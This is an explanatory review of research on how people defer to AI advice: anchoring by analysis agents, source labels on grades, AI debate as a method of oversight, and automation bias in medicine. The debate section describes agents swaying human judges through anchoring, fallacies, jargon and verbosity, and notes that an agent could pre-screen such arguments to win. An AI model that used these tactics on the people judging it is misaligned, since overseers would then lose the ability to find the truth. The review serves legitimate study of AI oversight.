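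The result can be read as an anchoring index for a choice between two options. If one option counts as 1 and the other as 0, the two anchors are 1 apart, and the index is the difference between the shares of each group that chose the first option. If 86% of choices follow the lean in both groups, the shares are 86% and 14%, and the difference is 72 percentage points. This is also the effect Herdagdelen and colleagues report.

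The 72 is a better measure of the agent's influence than the 86, which includes agreement by chance. Suppose that, out of 100 decisions, the coin determined 72, and in the other 28 the analysts would have chosen the same option whatever the agent favoured. The agent's lean would match about half of those 28 by chance, giving 72 + 14 = 86 matches. If some analysts chose an option because the agent opposed it, the agent must have affected more than 72 decisions, because those choices cancel out part of the measured effect.

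Unlike people in judge-advisor experiments, these analysts never had to write down a first judgement. Doing so might have made them harder to sway. Random assignment by coin flip measures the agent's influence only across a group, so it can't show whether a particular analyst would have weighted every farm equally without the agent. It also can't show whether the agent persuaded the analysts or they just went along with it.

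The 72-point difference is between agents that pushed in opposite directions, so it doesn't measure the effect of adding an ordinary agent. But an ordinary agent may not be neutral. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned lean, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, though those runs don't show how hard it would argue for them in conversation.

The study also used only one task, with synthetic data. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, so they had little reason to hold strong views on how to measure a farm's productivity. Just under a third had two years' experience or less in analysis. The researchers registered their statistical analysis plan only after 17 participants had started, but the late registration is unlikely to explain an effect as large as 72 points.

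This trial comes closer to a live deliberation than most experiments on advice, because the analyst and the agent could answer each other for about an hour. But each analyst had only one agent. If the executive's three agents lean in different directions, she will hear the case for both options, which these analysts rarely did. If all three run on the same model, they may share its usual preference, and she may hear the same case three times. She also joins after two rounds, so the agents will have framed the question before she forms a view, unless she wrote hers down first, as an answer-first procedure requires. The trial can't show whether these differences together would strengthen or weaken the effect of the agents' framing.

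### Experts who push back

Other experts give AI too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave professional radiologists an AI's predictions, extra information about the context of the case, or both. The extra information improved their performance on average, but the predictions didn't. The radiologists underweighted the predictions and also treated them as independent of what they already knew. The second mistake works in the opposite direction to the first, because someone who counts overlapping evidence twice will be too confident when the AI agrees with her.

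Radiologists read scans themselves and have trained opinions about them, whereas many of the analysts probably had no opinion when the agent first spoke. The analysts also heard arguments, while the radiologists received predictions. Either difference might explain why one group resisted and the other mostly followed, but the two studies used tasks too different for a comparison to show whether either does.

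Analysts who had taken a side kept it in 40% of the cases where the agent opposed them. The analysts also seem to have resisted more on the final recommendation than on the choices that led to it. This may be because a recommendation to close a service is clearly a decision, while the weighting of farms can look like a technical detail to leave to the software. If so, the executive may examine the agents' final proposal closely but accept the cost categories behind it without question.

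### The same mark from a colleague or an AI

The stated source of a suggestion is also part of its framing. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), a preregistered study in PNAS Nexus, tested the effect of the stated source on 1,339 teachers in Greece.

Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list stating which were right, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The suggestion was too harsh for exercises with four right answers, where the fair mark was 8, and too lenient for those with one, where it was 2. The researchers randomly assigned teachers to be told that the suggested mark came from a human colleague or from an AI grader. Teachers then gave their own marks, and the researchers measured how far each was from the fair mark, which was 3 points for a teacher who kept the 5.

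| Suggested mark | Average distance from fair mark, "human" label | Average distance from fair mark, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.94 | 1.82 |

Teachers corrected overly harsh marks less when they thought an AI had given them. The raw averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. The reported effect of 22% comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences such as teachers' subjects and regions and estimates a gap of 0.30 points. For lenient marks, the AI label made no significant difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of similar size.

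The headline of Monash University's announcement of the results, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, is too broad, because the finding holds only for harsh marks. On average, the teachers rated the AI grader's ability below the human colleague's in both scenarios, though the gap was smaller when the mark was harsh.

Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect on harsh marks to teachers seeing the AI as more able, and a good part to their seeing it as more responsible. This explanation is hard to accept as it stands, because a label that lowered the AI's rating for ability can't have worked by raising it. The teachers also rated the AI after choosing their marks, so they may have rated it partly to justify those marks. The researchers call this part of the evidence suggestive.

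The difference between labels is small compared with the mistakes teachers made under both. Teachers could easily work out the fair mark from the list of right and wrong answers, yet the average teacher was still 1.4 to 1.9 points away from it. The suggested mark of 5 may have pulled them towards it, but the study gives no anchoring index because every teacher saw the same number. It also had no group that marked the work without a suggestion. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) planned to include such a group in a registered follow-up, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, along with one that sees an AI's mark and another that also sees an explanation.

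Labeling longer policy arguments as AI-written did not make them less persuasive in a study of 1,601 Americans by Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, reports that the messages moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average, whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author. Most participants believed the label they saw. Perhaps a source matters more when it gives only a verdict, like the teachers' 5 out of 10, than when it gives reasons. Reminding the executive that an AI wrote the summary probably won't undo the effect of its arguments.

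None of these label experiments involved a discussion. Participants read one mark or one message and couldn't question its author.

### Is it a mistake to follow a defensible suggestion?

The analysts in Anthropic's trial did not meet the usual definition of overreliance, because the agent never recommended a wrong option. Whether they did anything wrong depends on what their judgement was for.

There is a good case that the analysts did nothing wrong. If two options are equally reasonable, an analyst who accepts the agent's choice loses no accuracy and saves time for problems that do have a right answer. Human colleagues also follow whoever makes the first sensible proposal. A coin flip decided which method the agent favored, but the analysts didn't know that, and they could reasonably assume that an agent arguing for a method had a reason to prefer it.

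The results with and without the agent seem to support this view, but the trial can't show that the agent caused the whole difference. IT之家 reports serious flaws in 6% of analyses done with the agent and 55% of those done without it, with median times of 65 and 90 minutes respectively. Only 11 people worked without the agent, and 新智元 reports that they had chosen to, so they may have differed from the rest in skill or in how they worked.

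The opposing case is that a defensible option isn't necessarily the right one for this client. Yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost measure different things, and a cooperative short of money may care about only one of them. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) makes the related statistical argument that a coding agent changes the hypothesis under test when it filters the data or constructs the outcome. The analyst may then report a correct answer to a question the board never asked. She can notice this only if she knows what the board wants, which the agent may not know either.

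A second objection applies when many people defer to the same model. In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, 146 research teams estimated the effect of a policy from the same data. The middle half of their estimates spanned 3.1 percentage points. When the teams were asked to use a shared research design, the range didn't narrow but was 4.0 points, largely because teams didn't follow the design exactly. The spread shows readers that the result depends on the analyst's choices. If all 146 teams had worked with one agent that nearly always picks the same options, they might have agreed far more closely without knowing any more about the policy. Even if each team's deference was reasonable, readers would mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

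The third objection is about responsibility. According to KIberblick, the researchers warn that organisations treat a signature on a recommendation as evidence of independent judgement, and that deference makes this evidence less reliable. A company that asks the executive to approve the agents' plan wants a second opinion, but it doesn't get one if she approves the plan on the strength of their arguments alone.

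The opposing case is stronger where the choice expresses a priority or where others rely on the person as a check. An executive can leave the spreadsheet layout to the finance agent, even if she would have picked another, but she shouldn't let it decide whether a successful launch means high sales or low losses. Some choices, like how to weight the farms, fall in between because they look technical but turn out to decide the result.

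A person can test such a choice even though she often can't recognise it by looking. Before signing an analysis, Turner wants to be able to explain why each choice suits the question and how the conclusion would change under the alternatives. Agents make the second part easy, because they can redo the work with the options they passed over. If the executive asks for this and the recommendation changes, she needs to make that choice herself; otherwise, it hardly matters whose preference settled it.

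## Can a human judge find the truth when AI agents argue?

People usually pick the true answer more often after reading a debate between two AI agents than before, but the size of the gain varies a great deal. In the experiments described here, human judges were right 88% of the time after one kind of debate and about half the time after another.

Unlike the agents in the launch case, who try to agree, the agents in an AI debate must argue for opposing answers, and a judge picks one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this procedure in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. It assumes that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one. Suppose one agent argues that the regional partners have signed when they haven't. It has to invent a date, a signatory and terms that fit together, while its opponent only has to show that one of these is false.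 If the premise holds, honesty helps an agent win, and a judge who knows less than either agent can still find the truth.

Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI agent argues for an assigned answer and the judge can question the agent. The assigned answer is wrong about half the time, and the judge doesn't know when.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

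The best results for debate come from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read a science-fiction story and argued over a question about it for three rounds. The 21 trained human judges never saw the story, but a program marked every quotation that matched the text, so the judges knew which quotations were real. The judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with only the question and the two possible answers.

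The judges' mistakes suggest why debate did better. In 74% of wrong verdicts after a consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. In a debate, the opponent has a motive to produce that evidence. The most common cause of wrong verdicts after a debate, present in 67% of them, was that the agent arguing for the right answer had chosen its quotations badly.

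Khan and colleagues also tested the premise itself, using an AI judge. Agents won more often when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive agents. In consultancy, more persuasive agents made the judge less accurate. The AI judge also did worse when the agents couldn't use quotations, because an agent with the wrong answer could then make up its own version of the story. The experiment supports the premise for debates in which the judge can trust some of the evidence, but most disputes in a company don't come with a program that checks every quotation.

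### Does it help to question the debaters?

Khan and colleagues ran the debates in two forms. In the static form, the judge read a finished transcript. In the interactive form, the judge could ask a question or make a comment after each round, and both agents saw it before they wrote again. This is an interjection in the full sense, but judges were equally accurate in both forms. With roughly 240 verdicts in each condition, the experiment could have missed a difference of a few points, though probably not a large one.

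Khan and colleagues found this surprising, since questions let a judge steer the debate towards whatever she is unsure about. A likely reason is that these judges had no new information to add. They hadn't read the story, so they could only ask about it, and each agent already had good reason to ask its opponent the awkward questions. An executive who knows that the budget is now 40 million, by contrast, has a fact that neither agent has. The result gives us reason to doubt that an outsider's probing questions improve a debate, but it doesn't show whether new information would.

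### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people who already had opinions about COVID-19, half with mainstream views and half sceptics. They judged, for example, whether homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones. Each judge gave a first verdict, had three rounds in which they could question the AI agents, and then gave a second verdict. The 448 debates were therefore fairly close to a live discussion that a person joins, except that the two agents could never change sides.

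Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while the 448 consultancies changed it little, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges with mainstream views scored 15.2 points higher after debate than after consultancy. The abstract presents this gap as the largest improvement, but debate itself raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. The gap is wide because consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%. Consultancy raised sceptics' accuracy from 59.3% to 64.3%, so they scored only 4.7 points higher after debate than after consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance.

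The consultancies show how much depended on whether the consultant happened to be arguing for the truth.

| Consultant argued for | Final verdict right, if first verdict was right | Final verdict right, if first verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 89.6% | 74.7% |
| A falsehood | 49.3% | 18.9% |

Overall, judges reached the right verdict in about 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for the truth and 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If judges responded the same way to a more reliable consultant, they would do as well as with debate when the consultant was right about 70% of the time, and better when it was right 90% of the time, with about 79% of verdicts correct. Debate therefore has an advantage over an adviser that the judge has no reason to trust, which is the case its proponents worry about, but that is a poor reason to replace a usually reliable adviser with two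 agents, one of which always argues for the wrong answer.

### Measuring beliefs before the debate

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a newer debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and gave each person only one debate or consultancy. The topics were ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules.

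Participants first said which of two broad claims they believed, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. Roughly half of each group held the true belief. Participants then chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In one case, the choice was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for research and then lost interest. After three rounds of argument, they chose again.

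| Condition | People | Right at first | Right after debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI agents | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

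Carro and colleagues report a total of 507 participants, but these groups add up to 493. The sizes of the last two groups were calculated from the paper's percentages.

In the main debate group, 19 people switched from the wrong statement to the right one and 4 switched the other way, a statistically significant gain. In consultancy, 16 people switched to the right statement and 18 switched away from it. But average confidence rose more in consultancy, from 57 to 73, than in debate, where it rose from 58 to 68.

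The headline gain of 16 points needs caution. The debate group started ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more mistakes to correct, and the gap between their final scores is small enough to be chance. A final score of 57.6% among 92 people is also hard to distinguish from guessing. Combining the three groups that answered the same question before and after a debate gives firmer evidence. Among these 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 switching to the right answer and 25 switching away from it. This gain is smaller but very unlikely to be chance.

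The rules made lying harder than usual, so one might have expected judges to do better. Each agent had to keep its argument consistent with the broad claim on its side, whereas an agent free to choose its own falsehood would have picked something easier to defend. In the supersonic debate, one agent pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, and its opponent still had to argue that reliable supersonic flight had never been achieved.

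People who began with the false broad belief improved most, from 20.0% to 44.4%, while the others went from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change was significant on its own. Some of the beliefs counted as false are open to dispute. The researchers wrote the statements without having experts check them, and one claim they counted as true is that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs.

One group answered a related question after the debate. This was meant to show whether people had corrected the broad belief or just learned one fact. The group's score rose, but not significantly. Carro and colleagues see signs of transfer because its final score was about the same as the main debate group's, but the margin of error on that comparison is about 14 points either way.

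### Several judges, and a panel with AI members

Carro and colleagues then tested whether several judges do better than one. After the experiment, they sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and took the majority of the verdicts they had given before talking to anyone. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

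Both gains are about 19 points, but voting accounts for only part of them. A majority vote exaggerates whichever way individuals lean, so it lowered the groups' scores before the debate, when most people were wrong, and raised them afterwards. Voting added perhaps 4 to 7 points to the 58.6% that individuals scored after a debate. Weighting votes by confidence changed the final result in a net two groups out of 72, too few to show that it beats a simple majority. Khan and colleagues also found that pooling votes helped, with six judges reaching up to 98% accuracy.

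Talking to each other did not help people in the same way. Groups of two to four chatted for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

The mixed panel comes closest to a person joining a discussion among several agents. After reading the debate and giving a verdict, each person entered a chat with two AI agents, one using Gemini 2.5 Flash and the other Claude Sonnet 4. The agents had to defend opposing statements, and their opening arguments were already on the screen. Nobody told the participants what they were talking to. The chat lasted three turns, and each contribution could be at most 50 words.

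The discussion moved 9 of the 105 people to the right answer and 6 away from it, which is no clear gain, yet their confidence rose from 71 to 76. The AI members became less accurate. Those given the true broad belief were right 98.8% of the time after the debate and 88.4% after the discussion, and those given the false one fell from 32.6% to 24.4%. Unlike most experiments on advice, this one recorded both the person's and the agents' answers before and after they talked, but it can't show whether the person or the other agent made the AI members less accurate.

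The panel also differs from the launch case because its two AI members started on opposite sides, so the person rarely faced the united front that made people give up right answers in Tsuchiya and Baba's study. The person also gave an individual verdict at the end, and the panel never had to reach a joint decision.

When a panel of three AI judges, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, had to agree, discussion lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. On seven-member panels of the same model that didn't have to agree, judges in the minority gave up a right answer in 16.5% of cases and a wrong one in 8.6%. When the panels mixed different models and assigned personalities, minority judges gave up a right answer less often (11.1%) than a wrong one (27.8%). Discussion among identical judges did not inherently favor the truth, which casts some doubt on the premise of debate.

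### Winning by style

A debater can also try to win without better evidence. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four detective stories. One agent accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each debate had six turns, in which both sides set out the facts, then argued their case, then replied to each other. The judges hadn't read the story and earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

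The researchers rewrote one side's arguments and replies using one of four tactics:

- Anchoring, which builds the argument around information that the judge has already seen.
- Logical fallacies, such as presenting two explanations as the only ones possible.
- Jargon, which makes an argument sound expert without adding anything to it.
- Verbosity, which makes the argument longer and adds a supporting reason.

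The manipulated side was right in some debates and wrong in others. Two versions of each combination, plus one unaltered debate per story, made 68 debates. Each of 369 people judged one.

The tactics shifted verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. In an evenly matched debate, that would raise that side's chance of winning from 50% to about 59%. The estimates for individual tactics ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant on its own, and the data don't show that any tactic works better than another.

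The researchers had also selected the debates for their effect. Six AI models judged each manipulated debate first, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise, they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of tactics that had already worked on at least one AI model, and ordinary jargon or padding may do less. But a developer or an agent could screen arguments in the same way to win debates.

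Moving a tactic from one side to the other changes a side's share of the verdicts by about 17 points (twice 8.6). In Anthropic's trial with data analysts, where nobody argued the other case, reversing the agent's lean changed choices by 72 points. The tasks are too different to attribute the whole gap to the presence of an opponent, but an opponent plausibly limits how much style can sway a decision.

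Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so they chose the first speaker almost as often when it was wrong (59%) as when it was right (63%). Speaking first may have helped, but each story kept the same side first throughout. With only four stories, that side may just have had the more convincing case in most of them. Overall accuracy was about 52%, so the truthful side had very little advantage in these debates.

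Only 30% of the people who saw a manipulated debate could say afterwards which side was using the tactic. Those who could chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. Spotting the tactic may have protected them, but people who had already rejected a side may also have been quicker to call it biased.

### How debate can help while style still moves verdicts

These findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Rahman and Carro measured whether people judge better after hearing both sides. Liu and colleagues measured what happens when one side argues more manipulatively than the other. If each side is equally likely to be the more manipulative one, the manipulation will mislead about as many judges as it helps, and debate can still improve judgment on average.

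How much harm style does in a debate depends on how strong an advantage the truth already has. The shift Liu and colleagues found multiplies a side's odds of winning by about 1.4. Nobody has tested whether the same factor would apply in the other experiments.

| Debate | Truth wins, equal styles | Truth wins, style favours the truth | Truth wins, style favours the falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, with checked quotations | 88% | 91% | 84% |
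| Carro and colleagues, without them | 58% | 66% | 49% |

The falsehood's advantage in style lowers the judge's accuracy by 4 points when the debate includes checked quotations, and removes the benefit of the debate when it doesn't. The two experiments also differ in their questions, models and judges, so the quotations may not explain the whole gap between 88% and 58%.

What the debaters know also matters. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information she lacks, and less when it has to change a belief she already holds. They report a related result from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), in which debate helped AI judges only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. If two agents have read the same outdated sales file, even a long debate between them could give the executive no useful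 information.

Checking evidence seems a more promising use of a judge's time than deciding who argued better. Among the 242 people who explained their verdicts to Liu and colleagues, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. That may be because the physical evidence happened to point to the culprit in these stories, and nobody has tested whether telling judges to look for it improves their verdicts.

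## What happens when clinicians work with AI advice that is wrong?

In most experiments, clinicians become less accurate when an AI gives them wrong advice. Experience reduces this effect but does not reliably prevent it. The effect is best measured in medicine because researchers can independently establish the right answer in many cases, for example from a tissue sample or a panel of specialists. They can also add mistakes to old or invented cases without putting patients at risk.

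*Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2003 study in which physicians reading electrocardiograms were far less accurate with wrong computer advice than with no advice. In a 2004 study of mammograms, experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong advice in 33% to 48% of cases.

Nearly all of this research involves a single AI advisor, and in most experiments the doctor cannot change the advice. This resembles one agent handing the executive a finished forecast, which is only a small part of a live deliberation.

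### The mammogram benchmark

Later work most often cites the figures from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In that study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, which helps doctors decide what to do next. For each mammogram, a system that the radiologists believed was an AI suggested a category. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

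| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, got more than half of the cases wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

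The 60-point fall among inexperienced readers overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because it probably combines a loss from wrong suggestions with a gain from right ones. Nobody read the mammograms without a suggestion, so the two effects can't be separated. If these readers would have scored 60% alone, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. Sánchez also points out that the AI was simulated, that nothing depended on the readings, and that systems in clinical use are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40.

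In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them, which means they made more errors of omission. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately filled the test set with AI mistakes, so the size of the fall may not carry over to ordinary screening.

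### An AI that gets steadily worse

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors notice when a good system starts to fail. The 48 participants, whom the paper calls physicians, included 18 final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI that they were told had been 96% accurate in validation.

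The researchers had edited the recommendations by hand. The AI was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the on-screen image of the sound also came from a different recording, as an extra sign that something had gone wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Half of them had to classify each sound before seeing the AI's recommendation, and the accuracy of these first answers did not change significantly across the four blocks, so tiredness or harder recordings can't easily explain the fall. From the second block on, participants caught some of the AI's mistakes and were more accurate than it was, but they were less accurate than people working unaided.

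After the experiment, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said they had noticed a decline.

Doctors may find such failures even harder to notice in a hospital, where they see one patient at a time and often learn the right answer late or never. Sánchez describes a commercial model that hundreds of US hospitals were using to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated the model. Researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms.

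### Answering first did not help

In the last block of Schlicker and colleagues' study, participants who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw it first. The researchers had expected the participants who answered first to resist the bad advice better.

These results show no sign of the expected benefit from answering first, but they don't show that it does harm. Scores varied widely within each group of 24, and a rough calculation from that spread puts the 95% confidence interval for the gap at about −2 to 27 points. The two groups also didn't differ significantly over the whole experiment.

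In the last block, the advice could only make these participants' answers worse, because each question had two possible answers and the AI was always wrong. It contradicted every right first answer and agreed with every wrong one. Participants changed right answers that they had recorded minutes or seconds earlier. Someone who was right on eight of the ten recordings at first would have to change about three of those answers to finish near 52%.

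Writing down an answer greatly reduced conformity among Deutsch and Gerard's students, but they were judging the lengths of lines, and a heart murmur is harder to judge. A doctor who has heard that the AI is 96% accurate also has a good reason to doubt what she heard through the stethoscope, and it would be sensible for her to change her answer if the AI were still that accurate.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants came to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI. Among those who answered before seeing the advice, confidence in these unaided answers declined although their accuracy didn't. The claim that confidence declined faster than trust in the AI is less convincing. On five-point scales, average confidence after seeing the advice fell from 3.39 to 3.04, and average trust fell by almost the same amount, from 3.40 to 3.03. Trust ratings also varied more from person to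 person, so an equally early decline in trust would have been harder to detect.

### Planted errors in a chatbot's advice

The mammogram and heart-sound systems gave a category with little or no explanation, whereas a language model also gives reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when those reasons lead to a wrong diagnosis. The 44 physicians, all from Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half of the physicians were given recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

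Physicians given the error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given the recommendations with planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other group.

The average understates the effect of the errors, since only half of the recommendations in the second group contained them. If the planted errors did no harm on the other three cases, they lowered the score by about 28 points on each case where they appeared. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians never saw the errors.

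Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the results can't show whether it works. The physicians might have done even worse without it.

The trial also had no group without AI. An earlier trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, included one, and its trained physicians scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% with conventional resources alone. Physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% in this trial and 71.4% in the earlier one, so the cases, the physicians or the marking must have differed. Comparing the 73.3% in this trial with the 42.6% in the earlier one therefore doesn't show that advice with planted errors is better than no advice.

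### Advice during a consultation

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) is the clinical study closest to a live exchange. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model. In 140 of them, chosen at random, an AI assistant listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to perform. The doctor could then submit up to three diagnoses.

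A doctor's questions determined what the assistant heard, and its suggestions could change what she asked next. But she couldn't question the assistant or tell it that it was wrong. The assistant used two agents, one to search clinical guidelines and one to propose diagnoses, but the doctor saw a single display that never showed any disagreement between them.

Doctors included the right diagnosis among their three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant, compared with 62.3% without it. Their first choice was right in 57.0% of consultations with the assistant and 47.8% without it, but this difference could be due to chance.

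The assistant also generated suggestions in the 120 unassisted consultations, but the doctors couldn't see them. These consultations serve as a control, showing how often doctors make the same diagnosis as the assistant without its advice. The table, calculated from the paper's counts, gives the share of consultations in which the doctor's first diagnosis matched the one the assistant ranked most likely.

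| Assistant's suggestion | Doctor saw it | Doctor did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |
| Wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |

When the assistant's suggestion was wrong, doctors made the same wrong diagnosis 57% of the time after seeing it and 40% of the time in the control, without seeing it. Most of these errors therefore can't be attributed to the suggestion. Some cases probably led the doctor and the assistant to the same mistake. The assistant also received only the answers to the doctor's questions, so if she never asked about a recent flight, both lacked a clue that pointed to a blood clot.

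The remaining difference of about 17 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.09 after adjustment), but it is almost the same size as the 18-point rise in agreement with right suggestions. On these figures, seeing a suggestion made doctors more likely to choose it, and they were no better at resisting wrong suggestions than right ones. People facing Tsuchiya and Baba's unanimous panels had the same difficulty. The doctors benefited overall because the assistant was right in about 62% of consultations.

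The assistant seemed to help most with difficult cases. It raised accuracy by 44 points in the hardest quarter and lowered it by 8 points in the easiest. These numbers are probably exaggerated. The researchers classed a case as hard if unassisted doctors had done badly on it, and each case had only about three unassisted attempts. If those few doctors did badly by chance, the case would count as hard and then show a large gain with the assistant, even if the assistant hadn't helped. The same problem affects the finding that weaker doctors benefited most.

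The doctors had no access to reference books, the internet or colleagues in either condition, so the assistant may add less in real practice. The authors' affiliations also include Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

### A trial that found no trace of the AI in doctors' notes

There is some contrary evidence from real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Patients in two of the three groups first described their problem to a chatbot called PreA, which wrote a report with a medical history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Specialists read the report for an average of 15 seconds before seeing the patient. Consultations took 3.1 minutes when patients had used PreA on their own, compared with 4.4 minutes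 when they hadn't used it.

To look for automation bias, the researchers compared the notes that specialists wrote afterwards. A classifier did barely better than chance at identifying which notes were about patients who had used PreA. The specialists' recorded histories, examinations, diagnoses, tests and treatments also didn't differ significantly. Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that the specialists didn't directly adopt what the chatbot wrote.

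This is good evidence that the specialists didn't copy the report's text, but the researchers had deliberately made copying difficult by having them view the report on the patient's phone. A doctor can also accept a diagnosis and write it up in her own words. Of the 72 specialists who found PreA useful for their decisions, 63 named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features, which suggests that the diagnoses had some influence on them.

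The trial was also unlikely to detect doctors following wrong advice, because it included no planted errors. In a sample of cases, the chatbot's diagnosis matched the specialist's about two-thirds of the time, and in most of the rest the specialist had recorded no diagnosis. We can't tell from this agreement whether the specialists relied on the chatbot. The result does show that doctors can use a fairly good system in ordinary practice without it visibly distorting what they do, which an experiment full of planted errors cannot test.

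### When the advice is right

Experiments on wrong advice are weak evidence on whether clinicians should have an AI at all. In a Swedish trial with nearly 106,000 women, which Sánchez reviews, AI support raised the number of breast cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the work of reading scans by 44%. The rate of cancers that surfaced between screening rounds was no worse. In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%.

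The benefit is less certain when the AI proposes a diagnosis instead of marking a spot on an image. In an American trial with 50 physicians, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. The difference between the two groups was much smaller than the gain of nearly 30 points in Pakistan. The Pakistani physicians were trained to use the model, but they also started from a much lower score, and neither trial can separate these two explanations for the larger gain.

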